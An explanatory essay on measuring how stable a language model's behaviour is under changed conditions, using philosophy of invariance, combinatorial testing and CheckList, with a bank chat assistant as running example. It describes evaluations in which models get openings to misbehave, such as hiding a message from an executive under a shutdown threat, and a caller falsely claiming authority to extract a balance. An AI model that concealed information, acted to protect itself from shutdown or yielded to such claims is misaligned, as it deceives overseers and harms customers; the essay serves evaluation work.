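# Measuring how far a language model's behaviour stays the same when conditions change

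## What does it mean for a behaviour to hold over a range of conditions?

A *behaviour* is a describable regularity in what a language model does, such as refusing a certain kind of request. To measure it, a tester sends the model many requests and reports the rate at which its responses show the behaviour. That rate applies only to the conditions of the test. It may stay the same or change a lot if the requests use different wording or another language, or seem to come from a different sort of person. The *range of invariance* of a behaviour is the set of changes under which the rate stays within a preset margin of its original value.

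The idea is older than language models. In the 1940s, econometricians wanted economic relations to have a similar property, and philosophers of science later used the idea to say what makes a generalisation explanatory. Most of the definitions below come from these two fields.

### What there is to change

Suppose a bank runs a chat assistant for its customers, and the assistant must not state an account balance before it has verified the caller. The caller types a *prompt*. The bank's software puts a *system prompt* before it, which is a block of standing instructions that callers normally never see. This system prompt contains the verification rule. The model receives both as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

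It writes its answer one token at a time, and each token is a random draw. Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, describes the step as sampling from an estimate of what comes next. In symbols,

$$w_{n+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid w_1, \dots, w_n),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the tokens so far, $P$ is the distribution over possible next tokens that the model learned from its training data, and the tilde stands for the draw. Later training reshapes the distribution, but the draw remains. So the same prompt can bring a refusal now and a balance a minute later, and one response settles very little.

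A *scaffold* is the software around the model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls. The bank's scaffold looks up the account, runs the identity check and returns the results to the model. Each of these steps can vary too. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) lists chained model calls and inconsistent outside data among the sources of unpredictable output. It adds that users can supply infinitely many prompts, so no evaluation can test them all.

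Finally, a *judge* decides whether a response shows the behaviour. The judge may be an automatic check, a person with a written rubric, or another language model. *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (2026) describes all three and the known ways model judges fail. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), organisations increasingly rely on automatic grading, often by a language model, to compare systems. In the bank example, a check that searches for currency amounts would find "£412.60" but miss "a bit over four hundred". Changing the judge may therefore change the measured rate even if the assistant's responses stay the same.

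A range of conditions applies to one behaviour of a system, not to the system as a whole. In a small experiment, *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* replaced task-specific prompts with a generic "improved" template for Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model. The share of correct extractions fell from 100% to 90%, and compliance in tasks with retrieved documents fell from 93.3% to 80%, while instruction-following improved. The test suites were small and the model is old, so the sizes of these shifts matter little, but the same prompt change did move different behaviours in opposite directions.

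### Woodward's account of invariance

Biology, psychology and economics explain things with generalisations that have exceptions and hold only at certain times or in certain places. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) argues that such generalisations can explain without being exceptionless laws, as the traditional view requires, if they are *invariant*, meaning that they would continue to hold under a relevant class of changes. The set of changes under which a generalisation holds is its domain of invariance, and it can explain things within that domain even if it fails outside it.

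The changes that matter most are *interventions*. An intervention on $X$ with respect to $Y$ changes $X$ so that any change in $Y$ happens only through $X$. Woodward's example is a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so an experimenter who lowers the reading by lowering the pressure cannot tell whether the reading affects the storm. The experimenter should instead choose the reading with a random number generator and nail the dial in place. The correlation between reading and storm then disappears.

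The same mistake is easy to make with language models. Suppose the bank wants to know whether the language of a request matters, but the translation service it uses also makes every question curter. If the failure rate rises, the tester can't tell whether the language or the curtness caused it. An intervention on a model is therefore a deliberate change to one feature of the input, setting or system with the rest held fixed. An intervention that is also meant to leave the task unchanged, such as a rewording or a typing error, is a *perturbation*.

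Woodward distinguishes interventions on the variables that a generalisation mentions from changes in background conditions. Holding under background changes shows little, because any true generalisation holds under some of them. "All the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on January 8, 1999 are dimes" would have stayed true if Mars had been in a different position or the leadership of China had changed. It would have become false if somebody had put a penny in the pocket, because that would not have turned the penny into a dime. The same problem affects counts of passed tests. There is no limit to the number of changes that have no bearing on a behaviour, so passing a thousand tests of this kind is no evidence that the behaviour is stable.

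Another of his examples is the generalisation that men who take birth control pills do not get pregnant, which is true but not because of the pills. Similarly, suppose the bank's balance lookup has been broken all week. The assistant, which has been instructed to verify callers, states no balance to anyone, in any language, whatever they claim. Its failure rate is 0% under every condition, but the instruction is not the reason. A tester can find this out only by intervening on the instruction itself, deleting it from the system prompt to see whether balances start to appear.

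Invariance matters in practice because knowledge of a more invariant relation is more "exportable" to new situations, as Woodward's post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation* explains. A shot through the heart at close range kills whatever the weather or the victim's income. Knowing that a sheet of paper dropped from a tall building landed on a particular spot is hardly exportable, because it lands there only if the wind and traffic are exactly the same. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) has since formalised this idea in a model where a listener who may have to act on an explanation gains more from the more invariant causal relation. People want to export test results too, from the laboratory to the bank's real callers.

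### More and less invariant

Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward uses an example from Trygve Haavelmo. On a flat, dry road, one can establish an accurate relation between the pressure on a car's pedal and its top speed. The relation holds when the driver presses the pedal repeatedly, but it fails on a slope, in a head wind, with different fuel, or after someone cleans the spark plugs or damages the pedal. The engineering principles behind the engine still hold after all these changes. Nearly every change that disrupts the principles also disrupts the pedal relation, and many changes disrupt only the pedal relation. The pedal relation's range is therefore essentially a proper subset of the principles' range, so we can call the principles more invariant without any arithmetic.

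Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, compare generalisations in more detail and identify seven ways in which one can be better than another. One way is for its range to strictly contain the other's. Another is to be more accurate within the same range. For example, a bank might compare two assistants that both stay under a limit, one at 1% throughout and the other drifting between 1% and 4%. Two ranges may also overlap without either containing the other. It can then be reasonable to prefer the range that has the actual conditions well inside it rather than at its edge.

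They also object to ranges with gaps. Someone could alter Galileo's law of falling bodies to give right answers at a list of chosen heights and wrong ones in between, but they say such a formula would explain nothing. They therefore require a relation to hold throughout some range around the actual values. This requirement is hard to state for text because there is no agreed measure of distance between prompts. It still makes sense for features that can be measured as amounts. If the assistant passes with 500 and with 5,000 words of irrelevant text, we can't conclude that it would pass with 2,000.

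How a variable reaches its value can also matter. For example, a formula that predicts a plant's height from its total water and fertiliser fails if all the water arrives on the last day of the season. "Long irrelevant text" is a similarly coarse variable, since the text may be one pasted document or forty turns of small talk.

They rate turning a background condition into an explicit variable as perhaps the most fundamental improvement. Galileo's law of falling bodies holds near the earth's surface, while Newton's laws also cover Mars because they include the planet's mass and radius. Giving an assistant's leak rate for each language, instead of reporting only that "the assistant leaks in 1% of calls", is a step in the same direction because it makes language an explicit variable.

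Hitchcock and Woodward admit that these virtues can compete, so depth of explanation has more than one dimension. But they insist that invariance is different from *scope*, the number of systems a generalisation applies to. A neural circuit found in both snails and humans need not behave more stably than one found in only one snail species. Likewise, finding the same refusal in twenty models does not show that it is stable in any of them.

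### Imbert's objection

Cyrille Imbert argues in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (2013) that the size of the domain is the wrong measure for explanation. His example is Kepler's second law, by which the line from a planet to the sun sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

There are two ways to show that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out area at a steady rate. The general one uses the whole of Newton's second law, which implies that a body's angular momentum $L$ changes at a rate equal to the torque on the body. Gravity pulls straight towards the sun, so the torque about the sun is zero and $L$ is constant. A planet of mass $m$ sweeps out area at the rate $L/2m$, so that rate is constant too. The other derivation is a geometric argument in Newton's *Principia*. In one short step, the planet would coast from $B$ to $c$ if nothing pulled on it. The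 pull shifts its endpoint from $c$ to $C$, parallel to the line between $B$ and the sun. The triangles that $c$ and $C$ make with that line have the same base and height, so their areas are equal however strong the pull is.

We can use the general derivation to work out what happens when a sideways force acts or a third body joins in. We can't do this with the geometrical derivation, but it shows that the equal-areas law would still hold in worlds where the quantitative part of Newton's second law is false. Neither derivation's domain contains the other's, so Woodward's comparison doesn't settle which is better. Imbert finds this unsatisfactory. He argues that the geometrical derivation is better because it leaves out everything that makes no difference to the fact being explained, while the general one owes part of its domain to irrelevant content. He proposes judging an explanation by its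 domain of *strict invariance*, the circumstances in which it shows that the fact would still hold.

This is persuasive as a point about explanation, at least for this case, but Imbert concedes that Woodward's criterion seems more appropriate for control, which is what an engineer wants. For measuring models, the useful part is the distinction itself. Woodward asks how an outcome would change if things were different, and Imbert asks whether it would still occur. A range of invariance answers Imbert's question by listing the changes under which the assistant would still keep quiet. If the bank wants to repair the assistant, it also needs to know how the outcome would change, for instance how the failure rate climbs as the irrelevant text gets longer. The worry about relevance still applies, because a wide range is no evidence about why a behaviour holds, as the broken balance lookup shows.

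### A formal definition

A philosophical account of robustness in machine learning already has most of the pieces. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, define robustness as a relation between a target, which should stay stable, and a modifier, which somebody changes. They add a domain, meaning the changes under consideration, and a tolerance. The target $T$ is robust to the modifier $M$ over the domain $D_M$ with tolerance $\alpha_T$ if and only if

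$$d_T\big(T,\; T_{\mathrm{do}(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T \quad \text{for all } m \in D_M,$$

where $d_T$ is a distance and $\mathrm{do}(M)=m$ means that an intervention sets $M$ to $m$. How strict to be depends on the use. They would allow a clinical decision aid far less movement than a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers. The definition is still in service; Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, takes it as the unified account.

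Their formula fixes a domain and returns yes or no. A range of invariance turns the question round: fix the tolerance and ask for the largest domain on which the answer is yes. Let $b$ be a behaviour, $r_b(0)$ its rate at baseline, $I$ a set of interventions, $r_b(i)$ the rate under intervention $i$, and $\tau$ the tolerance. Then

$$R(b, I, \tau) = \{\, i \in I : |r_b(i) - r_b(0)| \le \tau \,\}.$$

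Where $b$ is a failure and only a rise is unwelcome, the bars can go.

In the bank's case, a failure is a conversation in which the assistant states a balance before verifying the caller. The bank accepts a failure rate of at most 4%. The baseline rate is 1%, so $\tau$ is three percentage points.

| Condition | Failure rate | Rise over baseline | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1% | | |
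| Rewording | 1% | 0 points | yes |
| Typing errors | 2% | 1 point | yes |
| After long irrelevant text | 4% | 3 points | yes, exactly at the limit |
| Another language | 6% | 5 points | no |
| Caller claims authority | 20% | 19 points | no |

In this example, the range of conditions is rewording, typing errors and long irrelevant text, and we assume that we know the true rate of the behaviour under each. If we had only measured rates, sampling error could put the long-text condition on either side of the threshold.

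Raising the limit to 6% would add the other language to the range, and lowering it to 3% would remove the long text. A range is close to useless without its baseline rate, because a bad behaviour can be as invariant as a good one. For example, an assistant that leaked the balance in half of all conversations under every condition would have the widest possible range.

Results for single changes also don't establish a result for combinations. Typing errors raise the failure rate by one percentage point, and long text raises it by three. If the two effects simply add, a caller who makes typing errors at the end of a long conversation faces a failure rate of 5%, which is outside the tolerance even though each change alone is within it. The combination is a further intervention, and it belongs to the range only if somebody has included it in $I$ and measured it.

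### Ranking two ranges

Suppose a second assistant stays within tolerance only under rewording and typing errors. The first assistant's range contains the second's, so the first is more invariant. A third assistant stays within tolerance under rewording, typing errors and claims of authority, but fails after long text. Neither the first assistant's range nor the third's contains the other. Woodward says of such cases that containment gives only a partial ordering. Lopez-Paz also orders invariances by whether one set of transformations contains the other.

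Counting the members of a range doesn't solve the problem, because the score depends on how the tester lists them. The first assistant passes three of five interventions, or 60%. If the tester lists ten rewordings, each with the same 1% rate, as separate interventions instead of one, the score rises to twelve of fourteen, or 86%, even though the assistant has not improved.

To go further one needs weights. Haavelmo asked for a non-negative measure of the "size" or "importance" of a set, on two conditions: a set never measures less than a set it contains, and the class of all the possibilities under consideration measures more than zero. The simplest such measure gives each intervention a weight $w_i \ge 0$, with at least one weight above zero, and adds the weights up:

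$$\mu(R) = \sum_{i \in R} w_i .$$

If one assistant's range contains another's, no choice of weights can reverse their ranking. The first and third assistants' ranges each include a condition the other lacks, so their ranking depends on whether long text or claims of authority gets the larger weight. The conditions they share don't affect the ranking. Weights might be based on how often each condition occurs in use or on how much damage a failure there would do, and these two approaches can produce opposite rankings.

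Information theory seems to offer a number without such choices. Let $C$ be the condition that the experimenter sets and $E$ the outcome, failure or no failure. The mutual information between them,

$$I(C;E) = \sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{e} p(e \mid \mathrm{do}(c)) \,\log_2 \frac{p(e \mid \mathrm{do}(c))}{p(e)},$$

measures in bits how much the setting tells us about the outcome. It is zero exactly when the failure rate is the same under every condition that has a positive probability. But $p(c)$ is in the formula, and it has to come from somewhere. The usual move is to make all interventions equally probable. For the bank's six conditions that gives about 0.048 bits. Give claims of authority a probability of 1% instead, divide the rest equally among the other five, and the result is about 0.013 bits, roughly a quarter as much, with every failure rate just as before. Equal probability is a set of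 weights like any other. It also brings the counting problem back, because splitting rewording into ten conditions changes the answer.

A related measure takes the logarithm in that formula for each pair of setting and outcome, and defines invariance as a low spread among those values. If six settings lead to three outcomes, with two settings for each, every pair contributes 1.58 bits, so the spread is zero and the relation is perfectly invariant. If six settings lead to four outcomes, two with one setting each and two with two, the average rises to 1.92 bits and the spread is no longer zero. This shows that a causal relation's influence can increase while its invariance decreases. The measure is the wrong tool for a tester because it tracks how evenly outcomes depend on settings. It gives the same perfect score to a system whose outcome never changes and to one whose outcome changes with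 the setting in a regular way.

### Which conditions come to mind

Weights based on probability alone would also miss part of how people judge causal claims. In *Woodward on Invariance across Background Conditions*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe imagines Samantha, who grows up in a racist society that denies schooling to people with dark skin. An intervention on the genes for Samantha's skin colour would change whether she learns to read. Knobe sets the probability that the society is racist at 0.99. Under racism, the genes cut the chance of literacy from 0.90 to 0.05, and without racism they make no difference. Although the link between the genes and illiteracy therefore holds in 99% of cases, most people are reluctant to say that the genes cause the illiteracy.

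Knobe's explanation is that people test the link against the conditions they think of, and that they think more readily of conditions they consider good. In his group's studies, the chance that somebody thinks of a possibility $x$ is roughly proportional to $F(x)\,e^{V(x)/t}$, where $F$ is how frequent the person believes $x$ to be, $V$ is how valuable they think it would be, and $t$ is a constant that sets how strongly value counts. For example, people think of a society without racism, even though it is improbable, because they consider it good.

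In a reply to Knobe, Woodward agrees that norms influence attention in this way, and adds that scientific disciplines have their own habits of attention. His 2000 paper gives the example of economists, who do not mind that brain surgery could make a selfish trader generous, but mind a great deal if a relation breaks down once people learn of a new policy. Robert Lucas made this criticism of the Phillips curve, the historical trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Woodward argues that values affect only which changes people examine, and that whether a relation survives a given change is an objective matter.

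This means the bank must use its judgement to choose $I$ and the weights. A manager who thinks mainly of ordinary customers will ask for rewordings and typing errors, and will get a table where no failure rate is above 2%. A colleague who used to work in fraud will think to include a caller who claims to be from head office, for whom the failure rate is 20%. That rate is the same whoever chooses the conditions, but the manager's report will leave it out.

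## Which changes should be tested?

The bank's manager and the colleague from fraud would list different conditions, and each would leave something out. A tester can do better by first deciding which conditions the assistant has to handle, then splitting them into features that can vary separately.

Engineers who build self-driving cars call the result of the first step an *operational design domain*, a statement of the conditions in which a system must work, such as certain roads, places and times of day. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems in general. For the second step, it refers to the classification tree method, which car makers use to try to cover as much of the input space as possible. The tester divides each aspect of the input into classes that don't overlap. The bank's domain might be written chats of up to forty turns in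 English or Polish. Language is then one branch of the tree, with the classes "English", "Polish" and "a mixture of the two".

The domain limits what the bank promises, but people can still send messages outside it. Someone who wants another person's balance could write in Welsh, so the bank has to test Welsh or have its software reject chats in Welsh.

### Eight families of changes

A *family of changes* is a group of interventions of one kind. Eight families cover most of what can vary around a language model.

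| Family | Example at the bank | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Characters and words | The caller misspells "balance", or asks in other words or in Polish | What the caller is asking for |
| Format | The request arrives inside quotation marks or as a list | The words of the request |
| Irrelevant context | Forty turns of small talk come first | The request itself |
| Persona and instructions | The caller claims to be from head office | The request, and the fact that nobody has verified the caller |
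| Incentives and stakes | The caller will lose a house purchase without the figure | The request and the verification rule |
| Tools and scaffold | The lookup tool returns the balance before the identity check ends | The model and every message from the caller |
| Sampling settings | The bank makes the model's draws less random | The whole input |
| The model | The bank installs a newer version | The inputs, scaffold, settings and judge |

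The first three families consist mostly of perturbations. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) gives a clean example, in which the task is to draw a random number from a stated distribution. The paper uses four versions of the request: the original, the original preceded by a remark about mild weather, a polite question, and JSON, a structured text format that programs use. All four specify the same distribution and parameters, and the paper takes 1,000 samples per prompt at the same settings.

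Changing the language takes more care, because other things tend to change with it. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) translated 18 dilemmas into English and put them to eight models, 40 times each. Every model kept its own access route (the software through which requests reached it), so that only the language changed. The paper treats the access route as a separate condition, which belongs with tools and scaffold.

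A sensible assistant might act differently after a change of persona, instructions or stakes, so these changes often don't count as perturbations. They are still interventions, and may be the most interesting ones for safety. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses 11 workplace scenarios that give a model an opening to do something people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message from a chief executive. The study varies 12 factors. One is an instruction with five values, which range from an order to defer to humans to encouragement to act without them. Another is a threat with three values: documents about shutting the AI down, a lesser threat, and no threat. The lesser threat is sometimes to a different AI, which makes it a useful control because the text still discusses an AI in danger but the model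 being tested is not the one threatened.

Sampling settings are easy to forget. *Temperature* controls how random each draw is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and at 1 it samples from its learned distribution unchanged. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0. *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026) compared ordinary prompts with structured ones, but ran the ordinary prompts at temperature 0.7 and the structured ones at 0. The paper acknowledges that any difference may therefore come from the structure, the temperature or both.

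When the model changes, the inputs have to stay exactly the same. *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested four models that answer questions about photographs, giving each the same stored images and question texts. A tester who replaces a model can then look for requests that the old model handled and the new one gets wrong. An average score can hide these new errors, because the new model may correct just as many old ones.

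### Lists, strengths and probabilities

Suppose the bank's staff write ten rewordings of the balance question. With a plain list like this, the tester can report which of the ten kept the failure rate within tolerance, but can't work out whether an eleventh would.

Some changes vary in amount, so testers can arrange them on a scale of strength. Wan and Wang simulate keyboard slips at four levels, where each editable word has an 8%, 18%, 32% or 48% chance of an error. With such a scale, testers can make claims like "the failure rate stays within tolerance up to 18%". These claims assume that harm grows steadily with strength, but it may not. When Wan and Wang changed image and question together, many requests passed at the strongest level of both but failed at a weaker one. For one model, lowering the question's level from four to three exposed more than half of the vulnerable requests that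 the strongest combinations had missed. One reason is that each level puts its errors in new places instead of adding to the errors of the level below.

A tester who wants to talk about conditions in general needs a probability for each change. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of intervention $i$ and $r_b(i)$ the behaviour's rate under it, as before. Then the average rate and the worst rate are

$$\bar r_b = \sum_{i \in I} \pi_i \, r_b(i), \qquad r_b^{\max} = \max_{i \in I} r_b(i).$$

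If the bank's six conditions are equally probable, the average failure rate is 5.7%. If claims of authority have a probability of 1% and the other five conditions share the rest equally, the average is 3.0%. The worst rate is 20% in both cases.

Random draws from the distribution give an estimate of the average with a margin of error, but they cannot establish the worst rate, because the worst condition may never come up. For example, *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a set of perturbations within a given radius of a prompt and a probability distribution over that set. Its main theorem is about the largest change in the model's output anywhere in the set, but it measures the average change, which cannot exceed the largest.

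Researchers choose how likely each condition is to be sampled, just as they choose the weights for ranking two ranges. Järviniemi and colleagues gave higher probabilities to conditions they expected to produce misconduct. For example, the AI's goals conflict with the company's in 75% of samples. This makes rare behaviour easier to study, but the overall rate of misconduct in such a sample does not predict the rate in a real office.

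### Checking that the task stays the same

If a rewording changes the right answer, a changed response is not evidence of instability. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that alters the questions in existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. It defines a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is removed. A misspelling can meet this criterion even though the model may split the misspelled question into quite different tokens, because the person who typed it still wants the same answer.

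Refusals and other conduct have no answer key, so the tester has to judge whether a changed prompt still calls for the same conduct. "What's my balance?" and "How much have I got?" call for the same refusal if the caller is unverified. "I've passed the check, so what's my balance?" adds a claim that the caller is verified, which is the one fact the rule depends on, so it belongs under persona and instructions rather than rewording.

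To check their criterion, Romanou and colleagues picked the four perturbations most likely to damage a question: typing errors, deleting small words, merging words and splitting words. The language model GPT-5 judged 100 altered questions per perturbation on each of six benchmarks, 2,400 in all. It found that five no longer had a reliable answer, so 99.8% passed. The failures make sense because splitting "greater than" can destroy a comparison, and deleting "of" or "to" can make a quantity ambiguous.

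Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and perturbation. They agreed with one another 89% of the time and with the model judge 94% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 99.8%. Two experts can disagree only if one of them thinks the question is damaged, so about a tenth of the questions or more must have drawn an objection from at least one expert. The experts were evidently stricter than the model judge.

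The five failures were also concentrated in two benchmarks and two perturbations, which cover at most 400 of the 2,400 questions. The judge's failure rate on those questions therefore averages at least 1.25%, which matters little if accuracy falls by ten points but a lot if the tolerance is one point. A tester should report the check separately for each family and look again at every altered question on which the behaviour changed.

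Another approach is to avoid edits that are likely to change a question's meaning. Wan and Wang's software never edits question words, negations, directions, words with digits or words shorter than four letters, and the typing errors it introduces never affect a word's first or last letter. Two people then read 300 altered questions and found the meaning intact in all of them, which puts the preservation rate above 98.7% with 95% confidence. However, real typists do hit the wrong digit and leave out "not", so these perturbations exclude some of the errors that people make.

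*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) uses a statistical check for added context. For 26 models, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question with the context and 30 without it. The differences in performance centred on zero, so the context did not generally give the answer away or mislead. The researchers note that this doesn't prove each addition neutral, since helpful and harmful ones can cancel out. The check also can't replace reading the text. Typing errors may lower every model's score even when the question remains clear, and a tester who discarded them because scores fell would lose the effect the test was meant to measure.

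### Seven million combinations

The 12 factors in *Propensity Inference* have 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 8, 5, 5, 6, 2, 8 and 8 values. The number of combinations is their product:

$$2\cdot2\cdot3\cdot2\cdot2\cdot8\cdot5\cdot5\cdot6\cdot2\cdot8\cdot8 = 7{,}372{,}800.$$

Not every scenario varies all 12 factors. The one about reviewing test transcripts keeps three of the two-valued factors fixed, which leaves 921,600 combinations. For a scenario that varies all 12, collecting 30 responses per combination would require about 221 million from each model. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 628,653 responses across 23 models and 11 scenarios, or about 2,500 for each model in each scenario.

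An obvious way to limit the number of conditions is to start from a baseline and change one factor at a time. This needs only 42 conditions, one for the baseline and one for every other value. The results are easy to interpret, but they show each factor's effect only when all the other factors are at their baseline values. The 12 factors have 1,251 possible pairs of values from different factors, and this design covers 517 of them because it never changes two factors from the baseline together.

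Testing changes one at a time can miss a failure that occurs only when two changes are combined. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide for software engineers from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of a program that crashes only if pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. If the baseline has normal pressure and low volume, lowering the pressure alone does no harm, and neither does raising the volume alone, so the tester reports that both changes are safe. Similarly, the bank's assistant might resist a claim of authority in English and an ordinary request in Polish, but give way to a claim of authority in Polish.

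Their remedy is a *covering array*, a set of tests in which every pair of values from two different factors appears at least once. In their example, a program has to run on 72 combinations of operating system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover all the pairs. For the 12 factors of the propensity study, a covering array needs at least 64 tests, because two factors with eight values each already have 64 pairs. Sixty-four tests are also enough, because a standard table with 64 rows covers every pair for nine eight-valued factors, and the 12 factors fit into it if the two-valued ones share a column.

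Random sampling picks each factor's value independently. The table compares the designs at 30 responses per condition. In its random design, every value of a factor is equally likely.

| Design | Conditions | Responses | Pairs of values tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor at a time | 42 | 1,260 | 517 of 1,251 |
| Random | 64 | 1,920 | about 1,078 on average |
| All pairs | 64 | 1,920 | 1,251 |
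| Every combination | 7,372,800 | 221,184,000 | 1,251 |

Random sampling does well here for such a simple method. It does worse when the tester wants every combination of three values. For ten settings with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues give 151 tests for a covering array and more than 900 for random choice. Random sampling also does worse when some values are less likely to be chosen than others. The propensity study gave its strictest instruction against misconduct and its order to consult humans a probability of 5% each. The two therefore appear together in about one response in 400, or about six of the 2,500 responses per model and scenario.

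In return, random sampling shows each factor's average effect over many backgrounds, and this is what Järviniemi and colleagues were after. If $p$ is the probability of misconduct and $F_1, \dots, F_{12}$ are the factors, they fit

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}),$$

where $b$ is a constant and each $c_i$ gives the effect of one factor's value. The effects add on the scale of log-odds, so the odds multiply. For the bank's assistant, this model would predict a failure rate of 7.8% for typing errors and long text together, instead of the 5% that comes from adding percentage points. An *interaction* is a departure from such a prediction, so whether there is one depends on the scale.

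The formula has no terms for interactions. The researchers tested a few involving one factor, found nothing significant, and tested no more because they expected interactions to be small and hard to measure. Interactions may be small on average, but when the researchers compared the formula with repeated samples for some models and scenarios, even a version with extra factors for each scenario explained only about half of the variation that depended on the conditions. Interactions could account for some of the rest.

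Using a covering array means assuming that a few factors are enough to trigger most failures, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. Kuhn and colleagues found this in ordinary software. In a NASA database, 67% of failures were triggered by a single value, 93% by at most two and 98% by at most three. Still, they warn that testing pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. The 64-test design above leaves out at least 448 of the 512 joint settings of its three eight-valued factors. Language models also need more runs per test. One run is usually enough to show whether ordinary software crashes, but if a pair of conditions makes a language model misbehave 5% of the time, a single response will miss it 19 times out of 20.

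To measure what smaller designs miss, Wan and Wang ran the full set of tests, changing 1,500 questions and their images in 40 ways singly and 400 ways in combination. The two best models answered several hundred questions correctly under all 40 single changes, but got 26% and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination. In one case, a model still gave the correct answer, "Black", when the image was slightly blurred or when the question contained a few misread characters, but it answered "Brown" when both changes were made. Chance alone is a poor explanation for these failures, even though 400 tests offer more opportunities to fail than 40. About 90% of the failures recurred in a second run, while under 1% of comparable passes turned into failures. All four models tested are small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to leading systems.

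They also compared ways of choosing which combinations of changes to test, with a limit of 25 per question. For the two best models, random choice found 43% to 44% of the vulnerable questions, covering arrays found 53% to 57%, and starting with the strongest changes found 65% to 68%. Ordering the combinations by how other models had failed worked best, finding 80%. A bank that already has results for an older assistant should therefore begin with the combinations that made it fail. To estimate the average effect of each factor, the bank still needs to choose combinations at random, because a sample chosen for its failures would exaggerate those effects.

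### Circular analysis

Choosing tests that the model has failed is a fine way to find more failures, but using the same results to explain those failures can mislead the tester. In statistics, *circular analysis* means using data to select what to study and then using the same data to draw conclusions about it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. A treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, so the researchers split the neurons by how active they were before the treatment. The treatment then seems to make the quiet neurons more active. But some of them were quiet only by chance when first measured, and would have become more active without the treatment.

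Järviniemi and colleagues describe the version of this problem that can undermine tests of language models. A tester writes a scenario in which the company plans to shut an AI down, and the model behaves well. The tester keeps rewriting the scenario until the model misbehaves, then removes the shutdown threat. The model then misbehaves less, and the tester concludes that it was protecting itself.

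This can happen even if the threat has no effect. Suppose the tester tries 20 versions, each with a true misconduct rate of 5%, and takes 20 responses to each. There is a 79% chance that at least one version shows misconduct in three or more responses, a rate of at least 15%. If the tester keeps that version and removes the threat, the next batch will on average show the true 5%, so removing the threat will seem to have reduced misconduct when the earlier rate was high only by chance.

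New responses to the chosen version would expose that error, but not a second one. Some rewrites really do raise the rate, and the tester has kept those that work alongside the threat. These rewrites may depend on the threat's exact wording, so removing almost anything from the finished scenario might then lower the rate. To check for this, the tester can make a separate version that keeps the threat but removes something unimportant of the same length, and see whether the rate falls just as far.

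As their main safeguard, the researchers in the propensity study tuned each scenario on random combinations of the 12 factors and kept changes that raised misconduct on average across them. They also picked the models for these trials at random. If half the trials include the threat and half don't, tuning should not favour either half. However, their sampling weights were uneven, and they acknowledge that this could bias the rates downwards for the rarer values. They registered their main questions and analyses in advance, which limits their freedom to pick a flattering comparison afterwards.

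The same data can sometimes be used both to choose what to test and to test it. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* objects to blanket bans on reusing data, and quotes a narrower rule from Kriegeskorte and colleagues: reuse invalidates a test if the test statistic would depend on the selection criterion even when there is no real effect. By this rule, the bank may choose scenarios by how little they cost to run. But if it chooses them by how often the assistant fails when the caller claims authority, it may not use the same responses to show that claims of authority cause failures. It should fix the scenarios first, then collect new responses with and without the claim of authority.

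Even with these precautions, the results come from scenarios that were tuned until models misbehaved. Järviniemi and colleagues think their comparisons between factors are sound, but say it is unclear how well the results carry over to more natural settings.

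## How do checklists and metamorphic tests work?

After choosing the changes, a tester needs a rule for how each one should affect the output. The bank's assistant should respond the same way if a caller misspells "balance", but differently if the caller passes the identity check. Testers can organise these rules with a *checklist*, which lists the abilities to test and the kinds of test to use. They can also run *metamorphic tests*, which compare a model's outputs for related inputs and can reveal a fault even when nobody knows the right answer to either input.

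### CheckList

Developers of language software used to judge it mainly by its accuracy on examples they had held back from training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) objected that such examples often share the biases of the training data, and that a single score makes it hard to see where a model fails. As an alternative, they proposed CheckList, a grid in which each row is an ability, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events, and each column is a kind of test. The examples in the third column of the table below are for software that rates the sentiment of a text as positive, negative or neutral.

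| Kind of test | What it checks | CheckList's example | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food" is negative | A verified caller who asks for the balance gets it |
| Invariance | A change that should make no difference | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline leaves the rating alone | An unverified caller who misspells the request still gets a refusal |
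| Directional expectation | A change with a known effect | Adding "You are lame" does not make the rating more positive | Verifying the caller makes the assistant state the balance more often |

Minimum functionality tests need correct answers, which templates make easy to supply. For example, combining two negations ("didn't", "can't say I") with two verbs ("love", "like") and three nouns ("food", "flight", "service") gives 12 sentences, all negative. The other two kinds of test work on unlabelled text, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use real tweets to airlines. They counted an invariance test as failed only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1.

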